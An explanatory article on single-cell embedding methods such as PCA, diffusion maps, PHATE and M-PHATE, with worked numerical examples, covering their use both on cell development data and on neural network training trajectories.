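# Single-cell manifold embedding methods applied to neural network training trajectories

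## How can a training run be treated like a population of developing cells?

Single-cell manifold embedding methods turn measurements of thousands of individual cells into a two- or three-dimensional map where similar cells lie close together. Biologists use these maps to follow how one kind of cell develops into others. Machine learning researchers use the same idea to study artificial neural networks, the layered programs behind most current AI, during training. Some of their methods come directly from single-cell biology, while others come from physics and the study of proteins but serve much the same purpose. Each method produces an embedding, which assigns a few coordinates to each high-dimensional data point and is meant to preserve chosen distances or neighbourhoods.

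The wider research programme is called developmental interpretability. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, likens it to embryology because it studies how the mechanisms inside a network form, rather than how they look after training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses similar vocabulary, dividing training runs into "developmental stages". The analogy is loose, and how far it holds depends on what one treats as the cell.

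### Cells seen once, networks saved many times

Nearly every cell in a body carries the same genes, but a nerve cell uses a different set of them from a muscle cell. A cell copies the genes it is using into RNA, and single-cell RNA sequencing counts those copies for each gene in each cell. *Integrating Dynamical Systems Modeling with Spatiotemporal scRNA-Seq Data Analysis* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene.

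Measuring a cell's RNA normally means breaking the cell open, so each cell gives only one row of data and nobody sees what it would have become. Sampling on several dates only partly helps. Moon, van Dijk and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Structure and Transitions in High-Dimensional Biological Data*, grew human embryonic stem cells for 27 days, took samples every three days and measured about 31,000 cells in all. A cell from day 6 is not a later state of any cell from day 3, so the data show how the population changed but don't follow individual cells.

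Biologists therefore have to reconstruct the order. They usually do this with pseudotime, a number that places each cell along an inferred path of development, typically based on its similarity to other cells. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space*, stress that such reconstructions are inferences, not records of what any one cell went through. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, cites method comparisons that repeatedly found the results sensitive to preprocessing, the choice of starting cell and the assumed pattern of branching.

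One way round the problem is to sample a cell without killing it. Chen, Guillaume-Gentil and colleagues (2022), in *Live-seq enables temporal transcriptomic recording of single cells*, drew about a picolitre of fluid out of each cell through a microscopic probe and sequenced the RNA in it. Between 85 and 89% of the cells survived, so the team could profile the same immune cell before and after exposing it to a bacterial molecule. Only 294 of the 641 samples gave usable profiles, however, and ordinary single-cell data are still snapshots.

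This difficulty does not arise with a neural network. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant of its own, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. Units between the input and the final output are called hidden units.

Training usually starts from random weights. A program feeds in examples and computes the loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. The program can save the weights at any point, and the saved copy is called a checkpoint. The network's training trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through, which can be described by its weights, activations or predictions.

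Saving a checkpoint does not disturb the run, so an experimenter knows the true order of the states, can follow the same hidden unit from the first epoch to the last, and can test an old checkpoint on new inputs months later. For *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations and collected 151,407 usable checkpoints. They recorded each run at about 70 moments, more densely at the start, when networks change fastest.

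Knowing the order also changes what one can conclude from a map. Moon and colleagues mapped their cells without using the sampling dates, and the map still showed a strong trend from early cells to late ones, which is evidence in its favour. By contrast, Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, linked each hidden unit to itself at other epochs before mapping, so the order by epoch on their maps is partly built in. Even without such links, neighbouring checkpoints often differ by only a short stretch of training and will land near each other on almost any map, so one should expect at least a smooth path from start to finish.

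### What to put in the cell's place

Gigante and colleagues treat each hidden unit at each epoch as a cell. Their first example is a network with three layers of 64 hidden units, which they trained for 300 epochs to recognise handwritten digits. Recording all 192 units at every epoch gives 57,600 points. In place of gene counts, each point has the unit's activations on a fixed sample of images, one number per image. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* extends this approach to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, so each point is labelled by sequence step as well as by unit and epoch.

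One can also treat the whole network at one checkpoint as the cell, as Mao and colleagues do. A single run is then one individual measured repeatedly, and a population requires training many networks. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) took this approach with transformers in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They described each checkpoint with 8,192 numbers by collecting 16 predictions from each of 512 fixed sequences.

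A point can also represent an input to the network. In *Visualizing probabilistic models*, Quinn, Clement and colleagues (2018) mapped 10,000 test images according to the digit probabilities that a network gave them. At the first epoch the images formed a shapeless cloud, at the 20th they had begun to gather, and by the 2,000th they lay in ten clusters, one for each digit. In a language model, the corresponding point is a token, a word or piece of a word that the model handles as a unit.

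These choices determine which questions a map can answer. A map of hidden units may show units taking on separate roles, but no point on it represents the whole network. A map of checkpoints can show two networks converging, but not which of their parts caused the convergence.

Comparing networks the way cells are compared requires numbers that mean the same thing for every network. In a table of gene counts, column 5 is the same gene in every row, but network weights don't line up this way. Suppose two networks judge whether a photograph shows a cat, one with three weights and the other with five. A list of three numbers can't be subtracted from a list of five, and there is no reason why the second weight of one network should correspond to the second weight of the other. The networks can instead be compared by their outputs on the same two photographs. If the smaller network gives "cat"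 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and the larger one gives 0.7 and 0.4, each network is described by a pair of numbers with a shared meaning, and the straight-line distance between the pairs is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. A network with a million weights could be compared with them in the same way.

The same problem affects networks of identical shape. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, rearranges the weights without changing what the network computes. Within a single run every weight keeps its place, so Lorch could plot runs directly from the weights in *Visualizing Deep Network Training Trajectories with PCA*. Gigante and colleagues decided against representing hidden units by their weights because units in different layers may have different numbers of incoming weights, and some of those weights may apply to parts of the input that carry no information.

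Mao and colleagues represent a network by its predictions, as a point with N(C − 1) coordinates for N inputs and C classes. Each input contributes C − 1 coordinates because its C probabilities sum to 1, so the last one follows from the rest. Their main image collection, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images in 10 classes, which gives 450,000 coordinates. Their smallest network has 0.3 million weights and their largest 43.9 million, but both are points in this same space. A network's position depends only on its predictions for the chosen inputs, so two networks that give the same probabilities for all of those images share a single point, even if they compute them differently or would give different predictions for other images.

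### PCA and multidimensional scaling

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest and simplest way to reduce thousands of coordinates to a few. *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical network that learns one half of its data first and then the other. To show the arithmetic with a toy case, we can represent each half by one example and describe each of three checkpoints by its loss on both examples.

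| Checkpoint | Losses | After subtracting the mean (1, 2) | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3) | (2, 1) | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| Middle | (0, 3) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1.41 |
| End | (0, 0) | (−1, −2) | −2.12 | 0.71 |
| Sum of squares | | 12 | 9 | 3 |

PCA first centres the data at zero. It then finds the line through the centre along which the points spread out most, measured by the sum of their squared positions on the line. Here, this first component is the diagonal along which both losses fall together. The second component must be at right angles to the first, which leaves only one direction in two dimensions. Explained variance is the share of the total squared spread that the chosen components capture. The first component captures 9 of 12, or 75%, and the two together capture all of it.

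The first component tracks the overall loss, and the second tracks the gap between the two halves of the data, which opens and then closes. Neither axis represents a single half, although the path does have a corner at the middle checkpoint, where the network switches from one half to the other.

For larger tables, a computer does the same with matrices. It multiplies the centred table by its transpose, which in the toy case gives a small matrix with rows (6, 3) and (3, 6). The components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions it stretches without turning. The eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches them, and they equal the sums of squares, 9 and 3. The explained variance of the first k components is the sum of the k largest eigenvalues divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

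Multidimensional scaling (MDS) starts from distances instead of coordinates. The distances between the three checkpoints are 3, 3 and 4.24. Classical MDS squares the distances, subtracts row and column averages so that the table centres on zero, multiplies by −½ and takes eigenvectors. On the toy table the nonzero eigenvalues are again 9 and 3, and the map is the PCA map up to a reflection. The two methods always agree in this way when the distances are ordinary straight-line ones. A variant called metric MDS moves the points until the distances between them match the table as closely as possible. Moon and colleagues prefer it for drawing because PCA drops whatever does not fit into the first two components, while metric MDS represents all of the distances in the plane, distorting some of them if they need more than two dimensions.

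The main advantage of MDS is that its table can hold any kind of distance. PHATE, developed by Moon and colleagues, fills the table by comparing random walks over the data. Intensive PCA (InPCA), developed by Quinn and colleagues, uses a distance between sets of predicted probabilities.

### What "near a manifold" means

Most of these methods assume that the data lie near a manifold, a smooth curved surface with few dimensions, even though each data point has many coordinates. For example, a coiled spring takes up three-dimensional space, but a single number, the distance along the wire, specifies any position on it. Two points on neighbouring turns are close in a straight line but far apart along the wire. PCA uses only straight lines and flat planes, so it needs three components to represent the spring and doesn't show that one number is enough.

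Moon and colleagues argue that a developing cell changes gradually, so neighbouring cells in the data differ only slightly. They argue that linking these small steps can recover the large-scale path, even where straight-line distance across the whole data set misleads. This could fail if cells vary in many ways or if the sample includes too few intermediate cells.

The claim that training is low-dimensional is nearly trivial for a single run. A network that moves in small steps traces a path, which is one-dimensional whatever the network has learned. The measured number of dimensions can also be low because few states were saved. S saved states can spread in at most S − 1 directions, so a run recorded 70 times fits into 69 dimensions even if the network has 43.9 million weights. The claim is more informative when it covers many runs, as in the title of Mao and colleagues' paper, because separate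 networks could have followed different paths.

Explained variance does not show whether the points form a manifold. The spring is one-dimensional, but PCA fails to reveal this, while two components can explain close to 100% of the variance in a flat cloud of points with no path in it. A plot with low explained variance can still be useful. In Carroll and colleagues' study, the first two components hold only 27.5% of the variance, yet the researchers could tell from them which of two known solutions a network was approaching.

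### Where the methods come from

Only PHATE was designed for single-cell biology, though its designers, Moon and colleagues, also tried it on Facebook friendships and photographs of faces. The method reached neural networks through Scott Gigante and Smita Krishnaswamy, who co-wrote both the PHATE paper and, in the same year, the paper that introduced M-PHATE, its version for hidden units.

InPCA comes from statistical physics rather than biology. Quinn and colleagues, at Cornell, wanted to see the shape formed by all the predictions a model can make as its parameters vary. According to the review *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021), ordinary PCA worked well for models with simple measurement noise, but not for models that predict probabilities in general. They tested InPCA on the Ising model of a magnet, the radiation left over from the early universe, and the digit-reading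 network. One of the Cornell physicists, James Sethna, later worked with Mao and colleagues to apply InPCA to training on a large scale.

Essential dynamics is PCA applied to the successive states of a changing system. It began with a simulated protein. In *Essential Dynamics of Proteins*, Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen (1993) tracked the motion of lysozyme, an enzyme from egg white, over nearly a billionth of a second. They found that 20 combinations of the 387 coordinates describing its backbone accounted for 90% of the motion. Neuroscientists later applied the technique to recordings of brain activity. Carroll and colleagues, who trace this history, count among its uses in deep learning the plots in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which were made by applying PCA to the losses of several language models on individual tokens.

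Applying this analysis to networks instead of proteins requires some caution, because Amadei and colleagues assumed a protein in equilibrium, which wobbles around a settled shape, whereas a network in training leaves its random starting point and does not return. The difference may matter because the protein motions that had not yet settled down all fell within the first ten components, and very little has settled down in a training run.

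## How do diffusion maps and PHATE draw a map of cells?

Diffusion maps handle curved shapes such as the coiled spring by using only the short distances and stepping from neighbour to neighbour to work out the large-scale layout. *Diffusion maps* (Coifman and Lafon, 2006) sets out the method for any data with a measure of similarity, and Coifman later co-wrote the PHATE paper. PHATE begins in much the same way but picks neighbours, compares cells and draws the result differently.

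### From distances to a random walk

The calculation starts with the straight-line distance between every pair of cells, based on their gene counts. A formula called a Gaussian kernel turns each distance d into an affinity, exp(−d²/ε), which is 1 for identical cells and close to 0 for very different ones. The bandwidth ε determines how far apart two cells can be and still count as neighbours. The table of affinities between all pairs is called the affinity kernel.

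Suppose we measure one gene in four cells, A, B, C and D, and get values of 0, 1, 2 and 4. With ε = 2, the affinity is exp(−0.5), or 0.607, for cells one unit apart and 0.135 for cells two units apart. For A and D, which are four units apart, it is only 0.0003.

We then divide each row of the table by its sum. Row A adds up to 1.742, so its entries become 0.574, 0.348, 0.078 and 0.0002. These now add up to 1, and we can read them as the probabilities of a random step. A walker at A stays there with probability 0.574, moves to B with probability 0.348, and so on. The rescaled table is the diffusion operator, P.

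| Cell | Affinity to A, B, C, D | One step to A, B, C, D (P) | Two steps to A, B, C, D (P²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (at 0) | 1, 0.607, 0.135, 0.000 | 0.574, 0.348, 0.078, 0.000 | 0.430, 0.381, 0.181, 0.008 |
| B (at 1) | 0.607, 1, 0.607, 0.011 | 0.273, 0.450, 0.273, 0.005 | 0.299, 0.385, 0.290, 0.026 |
| C (at 2) | 0.135, 0.607, 1, 0.135 | 0.072, 0.323, 0.533, 0.072 | 0.168, 0.343, 0.386, 0.103 |
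| D (at 4) | 0.000, 0.011, 0.135, 1 | 0.000, 0.010, 0.118, 0.872 | 0.012, 0.051, 0.168, 0.769 |

Multiplying P by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, because matrix multiplication adds up the probabilities of the routes through every possible intermediate point. The chance of going from A to D is 0.0002 in one step and 0.0076 in two, and most of the two-step chance (0.0056) comes from the route through C. The t-th power of P gives the probabilities for a walk of t steps.

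The number of steps sets the scale of the structure that the map shows. Coifman and Lafon scattered 900 points in three clusters, two of them fairly close together. After 8 steps, a walk was usually still in the cluster where it began, so the table of probabilities had three separate blocks. By 64 steps the two closer clusters had merged into one block, and by 1,024 steps the starting point no longer affected where a walk was likely to be.

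### Diffusion distance

Two cells are close in diffusion distance if random walks starting from them tend to end up in the same places. Coifman and Lafon define it as

distₜ(x, y)² = Σᵤ [pₜ(x, u) − pₜ(y, u)]² / π(u)

where pₜ(x, u) is the probability of getting from x to u in t steps, and the sum runs over all cells u. The weight π(u) is the share of its time that a very long walk spends at u. It equals the sum of row u in the affinity kernel divided by the sum of the whole table, which gives 0.249, 0.318, 0.269 and 0.164 for the four cells. Dividing by π makes a difference count for more at a cell that walks rarely visit. (Gigante and colleagues print the formula with the weight of one of the two compared cells in the denominator instead of the weight of u, which is a slip in the index.)

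For A and C after two steps, the sum is

(0.430 − 0.168)²/0.249 + (0.381 − 0.343)²/0.318 + (0.181 − 0.386)²/0.269 + (0.008 − 0.103)²/0.164 = 0.49

and its square root is 0.70. The same calculation for C and D gives 1.80. Both pairs are exactly two units apart on the line, but B lies between A and C, while there is nothing between C and D.

Diffusion distance adds up all the routes of a given length, so no single route matters much. If ten equally likely short routes connect two cells and a bad measurement removes one, the probability that a random walk gets across falls by only a tenth. An error can also add a route, when a stray cell lands between two unrelated branches and opens a shortcut. A method that measures the shortest path would then treat the branches as close, but a random walk rarely takes the shortcut, since the stray cell is just one of many places to step.

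This protection requires a bandwidth that isn't too small. Coifman and Lafon show that the approximation holds as long as √ε stays larger than the noise. Shrinking the bandwidth also requires more data. By their estimate, halving ε takes at least twice as many cells if the data lie near a two-dimensional surface, and at least eight times as many if the surface has ten dimensions. Within these limits, the method works well on simple shapes. When they added noise to a helix, it still appeared as a clean circle in the first two coordinates of the diffusion map.

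### Coordinates from eigenvectors

To turn these distances into a map, we need coordinates, which come from the eigenvectors of P. An eigenvector here is a list of values, one per cell. Replacing each cell's value with the average value one random step later multiplies the whole list by a constant, the eigenvalue λ. A list with the same value for every cell has an eigenvalue of 1, and the method leaves it out because identical values don't distinguish the cells. The other three eigenvalues in the example are 0.862, 0.467 and 0.100.

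An eigenvalue near 1 belongs to a pattern that random walks are slow to wash out, such as the difference between two weakly connected groups of cells. Fine detail and noise have small eigenvalues. Over t steps each pattern shrinks by λᵗ, so the diffusion map gives cell x the coordinates λ₁ᵗψ₁(x), λ₂ᵗψ₂(x) and so on, where ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the first two eigenvectors after the constant one. With two steps, the factors are 0.742, 0.218 and 0.010. The third coordinate hardly matters, and the first two put the cells at:

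| Cell | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.48 | 0.30 |
| B | −0.37 | −0.02 |
| C | −0.11 | −0.30 |
| D | 1.65 | 0.09 |

On this map, the distance between A and C is √(0.37² + 0.60²) = 0.70, and the distance between C and D is 1.80. Both match the diffusion distances to two decimals. *Diffusion Maps, Spectral Clustering and Eigenfunctions of Fokker-Planck operators* gives a theorem that map distances and diffusion distances match exactly if one keeps all n − 1 coordinates for n cells.

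The match holds only if each eigenvector is scaled so that its squared values, weighted by π, add up to 1. The definition of an eigenvector leaves this scale open. *Deep Diffusion Maps* (2025) gets the right scale by computing the unit-length eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix related to P and converting them into eigenvectors of P.

### Diffusion maps of blood and embryo cells

Haghverdi, Buettner and Theis (2015) adapted the method to developing cells in *Diffusion maps for high-dimensional single-cell analysis of differentiation data*. They argued that it suits the biology because a developing cell, like the random walk, moves through possible states with some randomness. But development runs mostly one way, while the random walk goes back and forth. Haghverdi and colleagues note that the map does not show which end of a path came first.

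Haghverdi and colleagues' main change corrects for uneven sampling. A laboratory may collect thousands of cells of one type and a handful of another, and dividing cells are more numerous at some stages than others. Extra cells along a stretch of development add extra routes, which makes its two ends look closer than they are. To correct for this, they divide the affinity between two cells by the local density of cells around each. They also set each cell's affinity to itself to zero, then rescale the rows as before. Coifman and Lafon had already shown the benefit of a density correction on points sampled unevenly along a closed curve. The uncorrected map tended to have corners where the points were dense, but the corrected map was a perfect circle.

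The modified method also treats a gene too weakly active to detect as equally likely to have any value below the detection limit, instead of giving all such genes the same low number.

The first test used simulated cells that branch into two fates and then branch again, giving four final types. With 600 evenly sampled cells, PCA separated the four branches about as well as the diffusion map. With 1,800 noisy, unevenly sampled cells, the diffusion map still drew four branches of similar size, while PCA and t-SNE (a popular method that focuses on keeping close neighbours together) gave noisier pictures and shrank the two rarer branches.

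For real cells they used measurements that other groups had published:

- In 597 mouse blood stem and progenitor cells, the map showed stem cells splitting into two lines, one of which split again. This agreed with the accepted family tree of blood cells.
- In 429 cells from early mouse embryos, it showed a split at the 16-cell stage between the inner cell mass and the outer layer, and a second split within the inner cell mass at the 32-cell stage. Earlier studies had found the same order.
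- In 90 cells from human embryos, PCA and t-SNE did almost as well as the diffusion map.

These tests are reasonable because the right answer was largely known, but the team judged the agreement by eye, and knowing the answer makes a branch easier to see. They also warn that when cells switch very quickly from one type to another, the sample may contain no intermediate cells, so the map shows a gap where there was a real transition.

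### Why branches spread over separate coordinates

A diffusion map is often hard to draw on paper because it can have more than two important coordinates. In the simulation with four final cell types, the eigenvalues indicated four.

An idealised case, in which several identical long branches meet at one point, shows where the extra coordinates come from. A random walk takes a long time to leave one branch for another, so the slowest patterns are contrasts between branches, for example positive values on the first, negative on the second and zero on the rest. With n branches there are n − 1 independent contrasts, so five branches have four. They all have the same eigenvalue, so there is no reason to keep some and drop others. A plot of only two coordinates will squash some of the five branches together, even though all four coordinates together separate them.

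Moon and colleagues describe the same problem in real data, where diffusion maps tend to put different developmental paths on different coordinates. This is useful to a program that sorts cells into branches, but it is a serious drawback for a person who wants to see the whole tree at once. Moon and colleagues developed PHATE to address this.

### How PHATE chooses neighbours

PHATE first sets each cell's bandwidth to the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. A single bandwidth for all cells is hard to choose because the paths between major cell types often contain few cells. A bandwidth large enough to keep these sparse paths connected can merge separate paths in crowded regions.

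A wide Gaussian has a problem of its own, since it gives even remote cells a noticeable affinity. PHATE therefore replaces the square in the formula with a higher power, α:

K(x, y) = ½ exp(−(d/εₖ(x))^α) + ½ exp(−(d/εₖ(y))^α)

This is the alpha-decay kernel, where d is the distance between the two cells and εₖ is each cell's bandwidth. At a distance of 1.5 bandwidths, the affinity is about 0.1 if α = 2, but about 10⁻²⁵ if α = 10.

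In the four-cell example, suppose each cell's bandwidth is the distance to its nearest neighbour, which is 1 for A, B and C but 2 for D. With α = 10, A and B have an affinity of 0.37, as do B and C, and the isolated cell D still has an affinity of 0.18 with C. All other pairs have affinities of practically zero. These affinities link the cells in a chain from A to D, whereas the ordinary Gaussian gave A and C the same affinity as C and D.

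Moon and colleagues found that k around 5 and α around 10 worked on all their data sets. *Analysis of the microglia transcriptome across the human lifespan*, a study of the brain's immune cells, lists the software's defaults as k = 5 and α = 40. At α = 40, the kernel is close to a plain cut-off. A neighbour 10% inside the bandwidth has an affinity of 0.99, and one 10% outside has practically none. Moon and colleagues report that changing k and α barely affected their results for α up to 10, a range that excludes the default.

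### How many steps to take

PHATE then rescales the rows and takes the t-th power of P, as a diffusion map does. If t is too small the map is noisy, and if it is too large separate branches merge. To choose a value, PHATE calculates how evenly the strength of the walk is spread over its eigenvalues. It raises each eigenvalue to the power t, divides by their total to get shares ηᵢ, and computes

H(t) = −Σᵢ ηᵢ log ηᵢ

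This is the von Neumann entropy. It is high when many eigenvalues matter and falls to zero when only the constant pattern is left. For the original four-cell table it is 1.18 at one step, 0.98 at two and 0.48 at ten. The exponential of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally strong eigenvalues, which is about 3.3, 2.7 and 1.6 for these steps.

In a large data set the entropy usually drops quickly at first, as the many small eigenvalues vanish, and then more slowly. Moon and colleagues interpret the quick drop as mostly the removal of noise, and choose t near the knee, where the curve bends between the two phases. To find the knee, the program tries each point on the curve, fits one straight line to the part before it and another to the part after it, and picks the point where the two lines fit best. In the microglia study this gave t = 8.

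Choosing t at the knee is a rule of thumb. A short side branch can also have a small eigenvalue, because walks leave it quickly, so the smoothing may remove it along with the noise. But the exact value of t often matters little. In data on mouse cells that researchers were turning back into stem cells, Moon and colleagues got nearly identical maps for every t they tried from 50 to 200.

### What the logarithm does to distant cells

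The biggest change is the distance itself. PHATE takes the logarithm of every t-step probability before comparing two cells:

Vₜ(x, y) = √( Σᵤ [log pₜ(x, u) − log pₜ(y, u)]² )

Moon and colleagues call this the potential distance. Differences between logarithms depend on ratios, so a change from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0.2. In diffusion distance, which sums squared differences, the second change would count a hundred times as much as the first before the weighting by π.

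Small probabilities mostly belong to distant cells, so the logarithm gives distant cells much more influence over a cell's position on the map. In the first table, the two-step probability of reaching D is 0.008 from A and 0.103 from C. That difference makes up 11% of the squared diffusion distance between A and C, but 82% of their squared potential distance, because one probability is more than 13 times the other. PHATE therefore places A and C largely by how they relate to the far end of the line. Across a whole data set, this helps keep separate branches in the right positions relative to each other.

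The potential distance also shows the ends of a path more clearly. When Moon and colleagues mapped points along a half circle, diffusion distance crowded them together near the two ends, while the potential distance did not. On a full circle, which has no ends, the two distances gave the same picture.

The drawback of taking logarithms is greater sensitivity to very small probabilities. The difference between one chance in a million and two in a million counts as much as the difference between 0.1 and 0.2, although it is far harder to estimate from a limited sample. Taking many steps first helps because it smooths the probabilities. A probability of exactly zero has no logarithm, so a program must replace it with some small value.

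Finally, PHATE uses metric MDS to place the cells in two or three dimensions so that the distances between them approximate the potential distances. This avoids the problem of the five branches, because metric MDS uses all the distances instead of keeping two coordinates and dropping the rest.

All of this requires a table with an entry for every pair of cells, which becomes impractical beyond about 50,000 cells. For larger sets, PHATE groups similar cells into "landmarks", runs the walk between them, and places each cell according to its links to the landmarks. PHATE mapped 1.3 million mouse brain cells this way in two and a half hours.

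To compare PHATE with other methods, Moon and colleagues simulated cells with known branches or clusters, added noise, and checked how well distances on each map matched distances along the noise-free structure. PHATE scored highest in 22 of 24 comparisons. However, Moon and colleagues designed both PHATE and the score, and they tuned the simulator to resemble their own stem-cell data. They also ran each method on its default settings, so some of the others might have done better with adjustment.

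### The embryoid-body experiment

The main biological test was the 27-day stem-cell experiment. The cells grew as embryoid bodies, floating clumps in which they begin to form the tissues of an early embryo. The team took a sample every three days, plus one of undeveloped stem cells, and collected data on 31,161 cells. They removed dead cells, the 20% of cells with the fewest RNA molecules, and the 20% with the most, because extreme counts are often caused by the measurement itself. That left 16,825 cells.

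Before running PHATE, the team adjusted the raw gene counts for the total count in each cell, took square roots, and used PCA to reduce the thousands of genes to a few dozen components that kept about 70% of the variance. Any pattern that PCA dropped could not appear on the map.

In the finished map, the cells spread out over time, and those from days 18 to 27 covered the largest area. Moon and colleagues coloured the map by pairs of sampling days, such as 6 and 9 or 12 and 15, so it shows the time trend at a resolution of about six days. They grouped the cells into 30 clusters using a ten-dimensional version of the map rather than the two-dimensional one. They then identified populations with the help of 80 genes that earlier research had linked to particular tissues.

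From this they drew a family tree leading from stem cells to the precursors of nerve, heart, gut and other tissues. The tree included three intermediate populations that nobody had described before. One appeared to lead to both nerve-cell precursors and the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that migrate and form many different tissues. The other two were precursors of heart cells and of the endoderm, the layer that produces the gut lining.

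The laboratory check covered two branches of the map, the neural crest and a group of heart precursors. To distinguish each branch's cells from all the others, the team chose proteins on the cell surface, CD49d for the neural crest and the pair CD82 and CD142 for the heart precursors. They used antibodies against these proteins to pull the matching cells out of a mixture, then measured the RNA of each sorted batch as a whole.

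The sorted batches resembled the cells in the chosen regions, as they should if the map was right. The RNA of the neural crest batch correlated most strongly with cells on the neural crest branch, and the heart batch gave similar results. The team also compared each batch with its region on the average activity of 1,213 genes that control other genes, and found correlations of 0.65 and 0.76. So the team had used the map to find real groups of cells that they could isolate by a separate method. The order of development is less certain because the sorted cells were also only snapshots.

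## How does M-PHATE put hidden units and training time on one map?

Multislice PHATE (M-PHATE), developed by Gigante and colleagues, puts every hidden unit at every epoch into a single calculation. Separate PHATE maps for each epoch would show which units respond alike at that epoch, but not how the units change, because PHATE can rotate, reflect or stretch each map differently. M-PHATE replaces PHATE's affinity kernel and leaves the rest almost unchanged. The new kernel has one rule for links within a slice, which is the full set of hidden units at one recorded moment, and another for links between slices.

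Gal Mishne, one of M-PHATE's four designers, also works on brain recordings. *Multiway Tensor Analysis with Neuroscience Applications* (Mishne, 2020) presents M-PHATE alongside methods for mouse neurons. The mouse data form a table of neurons, time points and repeated trials. Similarly, the data for a neural network form a table of hidden units, epochs and inputs.

### Making activations comparable

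The table lists the activations of m hidden units on the same p inputs at each of n epochs. Gigante and colleagues mostly use images that the network did not train on, although training images work too. In the sample code on the *M-PHATE* page of the Python package index (PyPI), the inputs are ten test images of each digit, so p is 100.

The first step is to z-score each unit at each epoch, which means subtracting its mean activation over the p inputs and dividing by its standard deviation:

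T(τ, i, k) = [a(τ, i, k) − mean(τ, i)] / sd(τ, i)

where a(τ, i, k) is the activation of unit i on input k after τ epochs. Suppose a unit gives 5, 5, 7 and 7 on four images. Its mean is 6 and its standard deviation is 1, so the z-scores are −1, −1, 1 and 1. A unit that gives 0, 0, 20 and 20 has exactly the same z-scores.

Gigante and colleagues treat such units as equivalent for two reasons. The bias, a constant that each unit adds to its sum, caused most of the variation in the raw table but doesn't affect how the unit distinguishes one image from another. The size of the differences in a unit's output across images also matters little, because the next layer can multiply a weak signal by a large weight.

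After z-scoring, the squared distance between two units is 2p(1 − r), where p is the number of images and r is the correlation between the units' activations. With 100 images, the distance is 0 for units with identical response patterns, about 14 for uncorrelated units, and 20 for units with opposite patterns. Placing opposite units farthest apart is debatable, since the next layer could turn one signal into the other by reversing the sign of a weight. Z-scoring also gives a unit that barely reacts to the images as much influence on the map as one that reacts strongly.

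### Links within an epoch and links across epochs

Two units i and j at the same epoch have an intraslice affinity:

K((τ, i), (τ, j)) = exp(−‖T(τ, i) − T(τ, j)‖^α / σ(τ, i)^α)

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between the two lists of z-scores. The expression is one half of PHATE's alpha-decay kernel, and the bandwidth σ(τ, i) is the distance from unit i to its k-th nearest neighbour at that epoch. Gigante and colleagues used k = 2 and α = 5 for all their maps. These settings give a unit an affinity of 0.37 with its second-nearest neighbour, but only 0.0005 with a unit one and a half times as far away. Because the bandwidth adapts, every unit has at least two neighbours, even in a sparse region.

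A unit also has an interslice affinity with itself at every other epoch:

K((τ, i), (υ, i)) = exp(−‖T(τ, i) − T(υ, i)‖² / ε²)

Here the bandwidth ε is a single distance for the whole run. For each unit at each epoch, the program finds the distance to the κ-th most similar copy of that unit from other epochs, and ε is the average of these distances. Gigante and colleagues set κ to 25. If a unit changes at a steady pace, its 25 most similar copies come from roughly the 12 epochs before and the 12 epochs after.

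The fixed bandwidth lets the map show changes in speed, because a unit has weak links to its recent past when it changes quickly and strong ones when it changes slowly. An adaptive bandwidth would widen when the unit changed quickly and narrow when it changed slowly, making the links between neighbouring epochs about equally strong. Gigante and colleagues contrast M-PHATE with an earlier method for finding communities in changing networks, which also connected each node to itself at other times but gave every such link the same weight.

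Neither formula contains the epoch numbers. The link between copies of a unit at epochs 10 and 200 is stronger when their activations are more similar. Shuffling the checkpoints would only rearrange the rows and columns of the kernel. M-PHATE therefore builds in the connection between copies of the same unit, but their order along a path depends on the activations changing gradually.

All other entries of the kernel are zero. Two different units at different epochs have no direct link, even if their activations are identical.

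A user can strengthen one kind of link relative to the other by changing k and κ, and this balance is the key to tuning the method, according to its PyPI page. Without interslice links, a random walk could never leave the epoch where it began, because the kernel would split into n unconnected pieces, one for each epoch. The kernel would instead split into m pieces, one for each unit, if it had no intraslice links.

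(Readers who check these formulas against the paper will find two wrong labels. The printed kernel has "intraslice" on both kinds of link, and the text describes ε as the intraslice bandwidth.)

### A kernel for two units and three epochs

Suppose a network has two hidden units, A and B, and we record it at three epochs. To keep the arithmetic short, we give each unit a single number per epoch instead of a list of z-scores. A has the values 1, 3 and 4, and B has 0, −3 and −4.

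We also set k and κ to 1. The distance from each copy of A to the nearest other copy is 2, 1 and 1, and for B it is 3, 1 and 1. The average of these six distances is 1.5, which is ε. The bandwidth within each epoch is simply the distance between A and B. With A1 standing for unit A at epoch 1, the kernel is:

| | A1 | B1 | A2 | B2 | A3 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 1 | 0.368 | 0.169 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 |
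| **B1** | 0.368 | 1 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.001 |
| **A2** | 0.169 | 0 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.641 | 0 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0.018 | 0.368 | 1 | 0 | 0.641 |
| **A3** | 0.018 | 0 | 0.641 | 0 | 1 | 0.368 |
| **B3** | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.641 | 0.368 | 1 |

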